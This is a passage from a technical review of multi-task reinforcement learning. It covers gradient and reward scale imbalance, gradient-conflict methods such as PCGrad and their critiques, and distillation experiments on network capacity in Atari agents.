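Later researchers found other ways to control scale. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most large Atari agents came to use a squashing function, which compresses large values much more than small ones. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) divides each task's rewards by an estimate of the highest return so far. It also has the critic predict which of several ranges the return will fall into, rather than a single number. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) uses only the range prediction. The training signal for this prediction is a difference between probabilities, so it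 stays bounded however large the returns are.

### Unequal gradients in language models

Unequal rewards should be less of a problem in language models, because a common training method normalises them. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers score 1 and half score 0.1, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they would be the same if every score were a hundred times as large.

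Even so, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found large differences in gradient size between tasks. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling every task equally often and scoring every answer on the same scale from 0 to 1. One mixture combined programming, mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a second mixture, of three mathematics datasets, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, so the gradient itself was up to 5.7 times as long.

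These figures are unlikely to be due to noise. Noise makes a gradient look longer than it is, so Wu and colleagues split each batch in two and multiplied the gradients from the two halves, which cancels the noise on average. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the last attention block, as a proxy for the whole network.

Wu and colleagues found no relation between the size of a task's gradients and how fast its training reward was rising. Such a relation might have made large gradients harmless, because they would have marked tasks on which the model had a lot to gain. Programming had the largest gradients in the Qwen model but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic kept its large gradients through the second half of training, when it was improving least.

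They also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often. This should have raised average accuracy if gradient size were a good guide to how much a task can gain from training. Instead, it lowered the average in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and raised it by 0.9 points in the sixth. Most of the decreases are small, and Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is a poor guide to those gains, not that the method is always worse.

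Two tasks with equal room for improvement can have gradients of different sizes. Suppose their losses are $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and $\tfrac{33}{2}y^2$, and each is 1 unit above its minimum. The squared gradients are then 2 and 66, because the second loss is more steeply curved. Wu and colleagues give a general version of this argument, in which the ratio of squared gradient to remaining improvement depends on each task's curvature. Within one task the ratio may stay fairly stable, so gradient size can still indicate how much improvement remains.

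The training statistics did not explain the imbalance. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but the same advantage produced very different gradients in different tasks. Accuracy and the length of prompts or answers did not explain the differences either. This also points to a limit of PopArt. Normalising returns or advantages controls only the number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$, and the size of $\nabla \log \pi$ can also vary between tasks.

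Wu and colleagues also did not test whether equalising the gradients would help, so their experiments are stronger evidence of the imbalance than of any harm from it. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest imbalance as one possible reason why training a model on four tasks one after another raised its average performance by 24.9%, while mixing the tasks raised it by only 12.6%. They did not test this explanation.

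Work from 2026 gives some indirect evidence about remedies. *AgentRL* (2025) had introduced a method closely related to PopArt that rescales each task's advantages to a mean of zero and a variance of one. According to *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this equalises gradient scale but ignores differences in how tasks are learnt, such as how much exploration they still need. Given Wu and colleagues' measurements, it probably doesn't fully equalise gradient scale either. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's average score on long documents from 53.0 to 62.2 with new training data, then to 63.0 by normalising by task and giving hard problems extra weight. Balancing the tasks therefore mattered much less than the training data.

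GRPO also creates an imbalance between tasks. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens much more often in some tasks than in others, so a task can have little influence even when the designer gives it a large weight. Its method shifts weight towards tasks that are weak or have stopped improving, and fills each batch so that the usable prompts match the intended proportions. This raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The weights need to keep changing because the task that most needs extra weight changes during training. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the worst-performing data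 source changed about 20 times per 1,000 steps on average.

The most direct evidence that a dominant task can hold back another comes from distillation. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) trains one model to imitate several specialised teachers. With equal weights and one way of averaging the loss, instruction following would have supplied 88% of the combined gradient at the start of training. Reducing only the weight of instruction following produced most of the improvement in mathematics, but raising a domain's weight did not reliably improve that domain.

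*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds a similar imbalance between easy and hard problems. Easy problems produced larger gradients, and models made faster progress on them, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that gradient size can track progress within a task. Training only on hard problems was slower, but afterwards the model was more likely to solve, within 128 attempts, problems it could not solve before training.

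*ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides training among four programming tasks without using gradient size. It gives more training to tasks where the model's answers vary in quality and where the gradient points in a similar direction to those of other tasks. With the Qwen3-8B model, this method scored higher than each task's own expert on all ten measures, while ordinary joint training scored lower on all of them. The method also adjusts how far each task may move the model from its starting point, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the way training was divided.

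Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that mathematics and chat gradients differed in size and often pointed in conflicting directions. Dividing each gradient by a positive number can stop one task from dominating the other, but it doesn't change the angle between them, so the conflict in direction remains.

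## Gradients that point in conflicting directions

Yu and colleagues argued that the directions of task gradients, as well as their sizes, can harm joint training, and they designed PCGrad to alter those directions. PCGrad greatly improved joint training on a set of simulated robot tasks. Other researchers later got similar results by tuning ordinary joint training more carefully, which casts doubt on both the explanation and the method.

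The usual measure of agreement between two task gradients is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_j}{\|\mathbf{g}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_j\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between the loss gradients of two tasks, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{g}_j$, is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The gradients *conflict* if it is negative. A small gradient descent step $-t\,\mathbf{g}_j$ on task $j$ alone changes the loss of task $i$ by about $-t\,\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_j$, so when the gradients conflict, a step that helps one task raises the loss of the other.

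### When conflict does harm

Conflicting gradients are harmless in principle if the aim is to lower the summed loss. Joint training steps against the sum of the task gradients, $\mathbf{g}$, and a small step with step size $t$ changes the summed loss by about $-t\|\mathbf{g}\|^2$, which is never positive. One task's loss may rise, but only if the other tasks' losses fall by more in total. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them changes only the length of the step.

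Yu and colleagues suggest that conflicting gradients seriously impair learning when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much longer than the other, so that their sum mostly follows it. The loss must also have high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. Because a gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, the dominant task then improves less than its gradient predicts, and the other task worsens more.

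They illustrate this with a two-weight problem in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. The best solutions lie where the two valleys meet. Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached the floor of one valley and then stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

### How PCGrad changes the update

PCGrad stands for "projecting conflicting gradients". It takes each task gradient in turn and compares it with the gradients of the other tasks, in random order. If $\mathbf{g}_i$ conflicts with $\mathbf{g}_j$, PCGrad removes the part of $\mathbf{g}_i$ that points against $\mathbf{g}_j$:

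$$\mathbf{g}_i^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{g}_i + k\,\mathbf{g}_j, \qquad \text{where } k = -\frac{\mathbf{g}_i^\top \mathbf{g}_j}{\mathbf{g}_j^\top \mathbf{g}_j}.$$

The remaining part of $\mathbf{g}_i$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf{g}_j$. Gradients that don't conflict are left unchanged, so tasks can still help each other. The learner then adds up the resulting gradients and takes a step. An actor-critic agent does this for both the actor and the critic.

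Suppose a network has two weights and the task gradients are $\mathbf{g}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2 = (-6, 2)$. Their dot product is −6, so they conflict. PCGrad changes $\mathbf{g}_1$ to $(1, 0) + \tfrac{6}{40}(-6, 2) = (0.1, 0.3)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ to $(-6, 2) + 6\,(1, 0) = (0, 2)$. The table gives the first-order change in each loss per unit of step size.

| Update | Loss of task 1 | Loss of task 2 | Total |
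|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−5, 2) | +5 | −34 | −29 |
| PCGrad, (0.1, 2.3) | −0.1 | −4 | −4.1 |

The plain sum of the gradients makes task 1 worse, while PCGrad improves both tasks. But the plain sum lowers the total loss about seven times as fast, so any advantage PCGrad has in total loss must come from curvature.

PCGrad's update in this example equals $7\,\mathbf{g}_1 + 1.15\,\mathbf{g}_2$, so a designer could have produced it by giving task 1 about six times the weight of task 2. Kurin and colleagues proved that PCGrad always amounts to multiplying each task gradient by a factor of at least 1, and with more than two tasks the random order makes the factors random too. Changing the direction of the combined update is therefore closely related to changing the task weights.

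With more than two tasks, PCGrad can also fail to remove all the conflict. It adjusts the gradients in pairs and then adds them up, and the sum may still conflict with one of the original gradients (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026, *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*).

### What the theorems cover

Yu and colleagues give conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the total loss of two tasks no higher than an ordinary step would. Two quantities describe the gradients:

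$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|\mathbf{g}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_2\|}{\|\mathbf{g}_1\|^2 + \|\mathbf{g}_2\|^2}, \qquad \xi = (1 - \cos^2\phi_{12})\,\frac{\|\mathbf{g}_1 - \mathbf{g}_2\|^2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2\|^2}.$$

The first, the magnitude similarity, is 1 if the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. Let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the total loss in any direction, and $\ell$ a lower limit on its average curvature along the ordinary step. The theorem (their Theorem 2) requires that

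$$\cos\phi_{12} \le -\Phi, \qquad \ell \ge \xi L, \qquad t \ge \frac{2}{\ell - \xi L}.$$

In the example, the cosine is −0.95 and the magnitude similarity is 0.31, so the first condition holds. Since $\xi$ is about 0.18, the second requires the curvature along the ordinary step to be at least 18% of the maximum.

Suppose the total loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. Then $L = 1$ and $\ell = 25/29 \approx 0.86$, and the third condition requires a step size $t$ of at least 2.94. At $t = 3$, the ordinary step overshoots and raises the total loss by 25.5, while PCGrad lowers it by 12.3. At $t = 0.5$, however, the ordinary step lowers the loss by 11.4 and PCGrad lowers it by only 2.0.

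The condition on step size implies that $t$ is at least $2/\ell$, which makes the ordinary step too long to lower the total loss. A designer who noticed this could reduce the learning rate. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and PCGrad can also reach a lower loss than the ordinary step when steps are somewhat smaller. In the example, it starts to do so at a step size of about 2, where the ordinary step still lowers the loss a little.

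The theorem gives no guarantee for some conflicting gradients, whatever the step size. If $\mathbf{g}_2$ is $(-3, 4)$ instead, the cosine is −0.6 and the magnitude similarity is 0.38, so the first condition still holds. The plain sum, $(-2, 4)$, still makes task 1 worse. However, $\xi$ is now about 1.02, so the second condition can't be met, because it would require the average curvature to exceed the maximum. PCGrad's update would be $(0.64, 4.48)$, which improves both tasks to first order, but the theorem doesn't establish that it beats the ordinary step.

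Another theorem shows that if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the step size is at most $1/L$, PCGrad converges either to the lowest total loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops.

This exception covers the one-weight example from the start of the report, with losses $(\theta - 1)^2$ and $(\theta + 1)^2$. The gradients are opposed everywhere between −1 and 1, so PCGrad started at $\theta = 0.5$ would stay there with a total loss of 2.5, while ordinary training would move to $\theta = 0$ and a total of 2. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice, because training estimates gradients from small batches, and these noisy estimates are unlikely to be exactly opposed.

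The two theorems never apply to the same step, because one requires a step size of at most $1/L$ and the other requires at least $2/L$. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether PCGrad trains better agents at ordinary learning rates.

### PCGrad on Meta-World

Yu and colleagues ran their main reinforcement learning experiments on the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World. Its MT10 benchmark has ten tasks: reaching, pushing, picking up and placing an object, opening a door, opening and closing a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg, and opening and closing a window. MT50 uses all 50 Meta-World tasks.

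*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a version in which the agent receives 39 numbers about the robot and the objects, plus a ten-number task label. At each step, the agent sets four numbers that move the hand and control the gripper. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps and counts as a success or a failure, though the agent also receives a more detailed reward during training. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers don't all use the same rules. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025), for example, uses attempts of 150 steps.

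Yu and colleagues combined PCGrad with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. The agent solved all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. An ordinary shared policy and one with a separate output head for each task both failed on more than half of the tasks in each benchmark. Separately trained experts eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. If these comparisons are fair, PCGrad overcame severe negative transfer and made joint training need less data than separate training.

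PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the update, so Yu and colleagues tested each change alone. Keeping only the new direction worked less well than full PCGrad, while keeping only the new length worked much worse, at about the level of GradNorm, an earlier method that rescales task gradients. They conclude that the change of direction is important.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that conflict was the original problem. In the two-weight example, PCGrad gets its new direction by giving the weaker task about six times the weight of the stronger one. If one task's large rewards make its gradients too large, PCGrad may help by restoring the balance. An agent with normalised rewards might then benefit much less from it.

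The team also looked for the three harmful conditions directly, in the first 100 iterations of training on reaching and button-pressing. The curvature was positive and kept rising. Among the iterations with conflicting gradients, most met the theorem's first condition until PCGrad began to solve the second task, and fewer did after that. This fits the idea that the conditions hold an agent back before it has learnt anything useful. But the evidence comes from only one pair of tasks, and the measurements don't cover the step size. For the second condition, the team checked only that $\xi$ was at most 1, which is necessary but not sufficient.

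### Other ways to combine gradients

Several other methods choose how to combine the task gradients at each step. They differ mainly in what they count as a good compromise.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves every task by finding the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. If that average is not zero, a descent step along it lowers every loss to first order. In the example with $\mathbf{g}_2 = (-6, 2)$, MGDA gives task 1 about 87% of the weight, and both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves all the tasks at once and MGDA stops, even if a different trade-off would have a lower total loss.

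GradNorm is designed to make all tasks learn at a similar rate. It learns the task weights during training, so that a task that has fallen behind gets a larger gradient. It doesn't account for the angles between gradients. *RotoGrad* (Javaloy and Valera, 2021) treats gradient size and direction as separate problems. It rescales the gradients and also learns a rotation of the shared features for each task, so that the gradients point in more similar directions later in training.

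Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks near the average gradient for the update that most improves whichever task improves least. Staying near the average limits how much total progress it gives up to protect one task.

Nash-MTL treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem between tasks, where each task's gain is the reduction in its own loss. It picks the direction that maximises the product of these gains. A direction that barely improves one task makes the product small, even if the other tasks improve a lot. Multiplying one task's loss by 100 multiplies the product by 100 for every direction, so the best direction stays the same.

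FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimisation) aims to reduce all task losses by similar proportions. It tracks how each loss changes after an update and shifts weight towards the tasks that have improved least. It needs only the loss values, not a separate backward pass for each task, so it takes much less computation than PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad or Nash-MTL when there are many tasks.

### The case for a plain sum

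In 2022 two groups argued that these methods do no better than ordinary joint training. Kurin and colleagues included reinforcement learning in their tests, training SAC agents on MT10 and MT50 with a plain sum of losses and with several alternatives, including PCGrad and MGDA. All the agents had a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large weights in the actor, and normalised rewards.

No method was significantly better than the plain sum on either benchmark. PCGrad had a slightly higher average on MT50, and Kurin and colleagues suspect that its rescaling reduces differences in return between tasks, as PopArt would do with less computation. One MT50 run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

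Kurin and colleagues attribute the weak results of the plain sum of task losses in Yu and colleagues' experiments to a lack of reward normalisation. An earlier implementation with normalised rewards had done much better with the plain sum. The explanation is plausible, since unequal returns can ruin joint training on Atari, but Kurin and colleagues changed several settings at once. Their comparison supports the claim that a plain sum can compete with PCGrad, but it is weaker evidence that missing normalisation caused the original gap. They also reused their MT10 settings on MT50, where separate tuning might have changed the ranking.

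Kurin and colleagues propose that the special methods work partly as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. PCGrad and MGDA can stop at points where the total loss could still fall, much as happens when training is ended early. On CelebA, a set of 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, stopping early was enough for training on the plain sum of the task losses to match the special methods.

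Kurin and colleagues tested the role of conflict more directly in another CelebA experiment, using GradDrop. This method randomly removes entries from the task gradients where their signs conflict, meaning that one task's gradient would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Random removal that ignored the signs did about as well, so GradDrop's benefit doesn't seem to come from resolving conflicts between tasks.

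In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared multitask optimization methods, such as PCGrad and MGDA, with fixed weighted sums of the task losses. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine splits between the languages and six learning rates. None of the methods beat the best trade-offs reached with fixed splits. In most runs, the task weights computed by PCGrad, MGDA and the other adaptive methods barely changed during training, so these methods behaved much like a fixed weighting.

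The special methods fared worse when one language had little data. With about 41 million training examples for French and 0.6 million for Romanian, a fixed split near 30 to 70 gave the best test results for both languages. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse than the fixed split.

Xin and colleagues also explain how weak baselines could have produced the earlier gains. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as it did between repeated runs with the same settings. Repeating an experiment with different random seeds, the usual check for luck, would not reveal this variation. Published error rates for the plain sum on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, a wider gap than most papers report between methods.

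The two critiques disagree about how much tuning the plain sum needs. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient once they added ordinary regularisation. Xin and colleagues found that the weights could matter a great deal. On a two-task benchmark of street scenes, most of the best models gave less than 20% of the weight to the task whose loss was about ten times as large as the other's.

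An adaptive method that finds good weights in a single run would still be useful, even if the right fixed weights could have matched it, because those weights are hard to find when there are many tasks. Trying nine splits between two languages is easy, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and a grid search is infeasible for 50 robot tasks. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) suggest population-based training as a search method that needs less compute. They also found that good weights for a small network tend to work for larger networks of the same family.

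Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Reinforcement learning agents collect their own data, so an agent that falls behind on a task early may also collect less useful experience for it. Adaptive weights could conceivably matter more in this setting than in supervised learning.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant new test in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*. They rebuilt Meta-World with a different robot arm and a simulator that runs thousands of copies of the environment at once. Their main algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that learns only from fresh experience. They trained each agent on a billion frames and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives 95% confidence intervals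 for the average success rate.

| Agent | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 87–88% | 61–65% |
| PPO with PCGrad | 83–88% | 56–64% |
| PPO with CAGrad | 79–86% | 65–71% |
| PPO with FAMO | 83–92% | 73–76% |
| PPO with one output head per task | 81–88% | 71–77% |
| No critic | 88–94% | 73–76% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance, but in their tests PCGrad had a lower average score than ordinary PPO on MT50, and CAGrad did worse on MT10. On a second benchmark, in which a four-legged robot crosses obstacle courses, none of the three methods changed average progress by more than 1.5 percentage points.

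FAMO clearly helped on MT50, by about 11 points. It is the only one of the three methods that never computes separate task gradients, so its success is better evidence for adjusting task weights than for correcting gradient directions. The gain shows that an equally weighted sum isn't always enough, a possibility Kurin and colleagues had allowed for. Joshi and colleagues did not compare FAMO with well-chosen fixed weights, a comparison that would have tested Xin and colleagues' argument.

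The last row of the table suggests that the difficulty lies in the critic. Joshi and colleagues found the lowest cosine similarities between tasks there and saw no comparable conflict in the actor. When they replaced the critic with the returns of complete attempts, success on MT50 rose by about as much as with FAMO. They take this as evidence that conflict in the critic was a bottleneck. However, removing the critic also removes errors in its value estimates and any imbalance in their scale, so the experiment doesn't isolate conflict. PCGrad, which specifically targets conflict, brought no improvement.

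Such disappointing results may arise because the optimiser undoes the correction. Hattler and colleagues point out that researchers usually pass the corrected gradient to Adam, which modifies it again. Adam mixes in past gradients, which make up 90% of its running average at the usual settings, and scales each weight's step separately. A direction that was good for every task may no longer be good for all of them after these changes.

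The effect can be large. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry. PCGrad's update of $(0.1, 2.3)$ from the earlier example then becomes $(1, 1)$. The original update improved both tasks, but the new one improves only task 1 and raises the loss of task 2 by 4 per unit of step size.

Hattler and colleagues studied this with ConFIG, a method that computes an update that doesn't conflict with any task's gradient. After Adam has processed the update, their correction cancels the change to any weight that would now move against ConFIG's direction and enlarges the remaining changes to compensate. In networks trained to solve three physics equations, the correction reduced the error by 19 to 28% compared with ConFIG and Adam alone.

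Those networks balance several parts of one equation, so it isn't clear that the gain would carry over to agents with many tasks. Adam's scaling of each weight's update can't explain all the earlier failures, because Xin and colleagues found no advantage for the special methods on CelebA, where they used a simpler optimiser that lacked this scaling but still mixed in past gradients.

### Does conflict predict negative transfer?

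If conflicting gradients are a main cause of negative transfer, tasks with more conflict should usually suffer more from joint training. Most studies that have checked this are in supervised learning, and they found little evidence for it.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained image classifiers on a few target tasks, each with many different sets of companion tasks. They measured the cosine similarity between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient, averaging over 200 batches to reduce noise. More conflict was associated with several signs of worse optimisation, such as a more sharply curved loss around the solution, but had almost no relation to accuracy on new images. For one target, recognising kinds of fish, the companion tasks that conflicted most with it produced the highest accuracy.

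A similar pattern appears in language models. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, trained a model on eight language tasks, with and without a prompt naming the task. Without the prompt, the gradients conflicted slightly less towards the end of training, but scores were lower on all nine measures, so choosing a model by gradient conflict alone would have meant choosing the worse one. The model without the prompt presumably did worse because it couldn't always tell which task it was doing.

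*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* reports that larger networks tended to gain more from joint training, and that the choice of task weights made a large difference in unbalanced mixtures. But neither network size nor task weights had much effect on how often gradients conflicted, so the frequency of conflict can't explain much of the difference in transfer.

Those comparisons cover whole training runs, in which many things besides conflict could affect the result. *ForkMerge* (2023) removes some of these other influences by starting from the same partly trained network each time and taking one joint step. The correlation between conflict and transfer was still weak, and some of the worst negative transfer occurred when the gradients agreed closely.

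Negative transfer can also occur with almost no measured conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network that predicted hardness less well when it also learnt to predict electrical resistivity. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. This average is too close to zero to distinguish from no conflict, although the paper describes it as slight conflict. Unequal amounts of data are a more plausible explanation for the worse predictions. The network explained 87% of the variation in hardness with 5,000 resistivity samples, but 76% with 25,000.

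A cosine near zero is hard to interpret. Two random directions in a network with a million weights typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001, so gradients in large networks can be nearly perpendicular whether or not the tasks have much in common. Task updates in language models are also often close to perpendicular.

Gradient similarity also depends on the data used to compute the gradients. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that gradient similarity closely tracked how tasks were related when every task used the same molecules, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation fell steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules. When tasks share no samples, the cosine similarity of their gradients partly reflects differences between the samples rather than the tasks. This is a serious problem for reinforcement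 learning, where a door-opening task and a peg-insertion task have almost no observations in common.

The supervised results may still understate how much conflict affects agents. They mostly concern accuracy on new examples, whereas researchers usually score a multitask agent on the tasks it trained on. Slower or less complete optimisation directly lowers that score, and conflict was associated with worse optimisation in the image experiments. Testing this would require measuring conflict and transfer for each task in the same set of agents. Yu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both measured conflict during reinforcement learning, but neither team compared it with transfer on each task.

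## Whether tasks run out of room in the network

Gradient conflict predicts negative transfer poorly, and balancing the rewards closed only part of IMPALA's gap on Atari. Another possible explanation is that one network is too small for so many tasks. Researchers often describe tasks as competing for capacity, but the phrase covers three different problems, and a bigger network does not fix all of them.

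Taken literally, running out of room means that no setting of the network's weights performs all the tasks well. One example is the one-weight network whose two tasks need weights of 1 and −1. Researchers can check for this by training an expert on each task and distilling all the experts into one network of the size in question. If that network matches the experts, suitable weights exist and capacity is not the limit. If it falls short, the result is ambiguous, because distillation is also a form of training and may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

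Even if suitable weights exist, training on reward may not find them. A sign of this is that a network distilled from experts outperforms one of the same size trained jointly on the tasks' rewards.

A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. Its weights could represent a new task's policy, but earlier training has left them in a state from which further updates make little progress. To detect this, researchers train two networks of the same size on a new task, one that has already learnt other tasks and one with fresh random weights. If only the fresh network succeeds, the other network's failure can't be due to its size.

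### Copying experts into one network

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained a separate DQN, the *teacher*, on each of ten Atari games. A DQN predicts the return $Q(s,a)$ for every available action and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. The team recorded the screens and predictions while the teachers played, then trained a new network, the *student*, on the recordings.

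Copying the predictions directly can work badly, because the returns for different actions are often almost equal. If one action is worth 1.02 and another 1.00, a student that is wrong by 0.02 on each has a tiny squared error but may prefer the worse action. The method therefore turns the teacher's predictions into probabilities,

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}},$$

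and trains the student to match those. With $\tau = 0.01$, the value that worked best, the better action in the example gets a probability of 88%. With $\tau = 1$ it would get only 50.5%. In Breakout, a student of the same size as its teacher kept 95% of the teacher's score when it learnt the probabilities and 34% when it learnt the raw predictions.

For the main comparison, Rusu and colleagues used one network for three games. It has 1.88 million weights, only 11% more than a single teacher. The games share about 90% of the weights, and each has its own small output network. They trained this network once by distillation and once with the ordinary DQN algorithm, jointly on reward from the three games. The table gives scores as a percentage of the teacher's, and includes students that learnt only one game.

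| Game | Joint training on reward | Student of three games | Student of one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90% | 102% | 104% |
| Pong | 74% | 104% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 87% | 150% | 155% |
| Geometric mean | 84% | 117% | 117% |

The network had room for all three policies, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the joint agent's lower scores. The three-game student scored far above its teacher in Q*bert, but the student that learnt only Q*bert had the same lead, so the gain didn't come from positive transfer. Distillation itself seems to reduce the noise in a teacher's policy. Sharing the network made little difference to scores compared with training a separate student for each game.

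The results were more mixed with ten games. The student had 6.76 million weights, four times as many as one teacher but only 40% as many as all ten together, and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores. It beat its teachers on five games but kept only 71% of the teacher's score in Breakout, 55% in Beamrider and 32% in Space Invaders. It probably had enough weights in total, since students with just 62,000 weights, each trained on a single game, kept 79% in Breakout and 75% in Beamrider. But most of the ten-game student's weights are in one late layer. Each of its convolutional layers has 64 filters, the patterns it looks for in the image, whereas ten of the tiny students would have a total of 160 per layer. The ten-game student may therefore have had too few filters in its early layers, or the games may have interfered with each other during distillation.

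Even so, joint training on reward did far worse. In preliminary experiments, Rusu and colleagues found that a DQN trained jointly on the ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) set a stricter test in *Actor-Mimic* by distilling eight DQN experts into a network with the same architecture as a single expert and one set of outputs for all the games. During training, the student network chose the actions and learned to copy the experts' action probabilities. The table compares the student's scores with the experts', first using the average over the last ten evaluations and then the best evaluation.

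| Game | Late average, relative to expert | Best score, relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288% | 108% |
| Breakout | 127% | 98% |
| Enduro | 109% | 85% |
| Boxing | 94% | 93% |
| Pong | 78% | 93% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 64% |
| Crazy Climber | 59% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 24% |

Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which overstates its results on Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. The Atlantis figure also makes the student look better than it was, because the expert averaged only 57,000 points at the end of training after reaching 541,000 at its best. Across games, the geometric mean of the student's scores relative to the expert's is 87% for the late averages and 72% for the best scores, so some loss remains. On Seaquest, where the expert was weak, Parisotto and colleagues suggest that a poor policy may be hard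 to copy.

The same network trained jointly on reward was less stable and scored lower. It often learnt to play a few games reasonably well, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress in others, such as Breakout and Pong. Parisotto and colleagues then gave each game its own copy of the late layers and shared only the convolutional ones. Although the late layers hold most of the network's weights, having eight copies of them hardly improved the results. Separate critic outputs alone had similarly failed to help IMPALA.

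The two sets of experiments rule out a lack of room for the policies as the main reason these joint DQNs failed. They don't identify what goes wrong in training, because distillation removes several difficulties at once. The student doesn't have to discover rewards, its teachers' policies stay fixed while it learns, and the probabilities it copies lie between 0 and 1 however large a game's returns are. It also doesn't have to predict returns, whereas an agent trained on reward needs good value estimates for every task as well as good actions. A network with room for all the policies may therefore still lack room for all the values.

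### What a larger network changes

A larger network can represent more, but it is often easier to train too, so a gain from extra size doesn't prove that the smaller network lacked capacity. On single games, students with 113,000 weights, 7% of a teacher's, averaged 102% of their teachers' scores over the ten games. Yet smaller DQNs that learnt directly from reward had done considerably worse than full-sized ones. Rusu and colleagues suspect that a large network learns faster from rare episodes with high returns.

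A drop in performance with size is easier to interpret. An ordinary wider network can reproduce a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero, so its best possible score is at least as high. If it scores lower, something went wrong in training.

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) describes a single agent that learnt 40 Atari games entirely from recordings of DQNs in training, so it didn't have to explore. An earlier study of the same games found that IMPALA-type networks got no better, and sometimes worse, as they grew wider. The 2022 agent used ResNets, deep image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. These improved with size, up to 80 million weights in the main experiments.

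How much a larger network helped also depended on whether the critic predicted the return as a single number, with a *squared-error* loss, or as probabilities over ranges of values, with a *cross-entropy* loss. The table gives the median human-normalised score over the 40 games.

| Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
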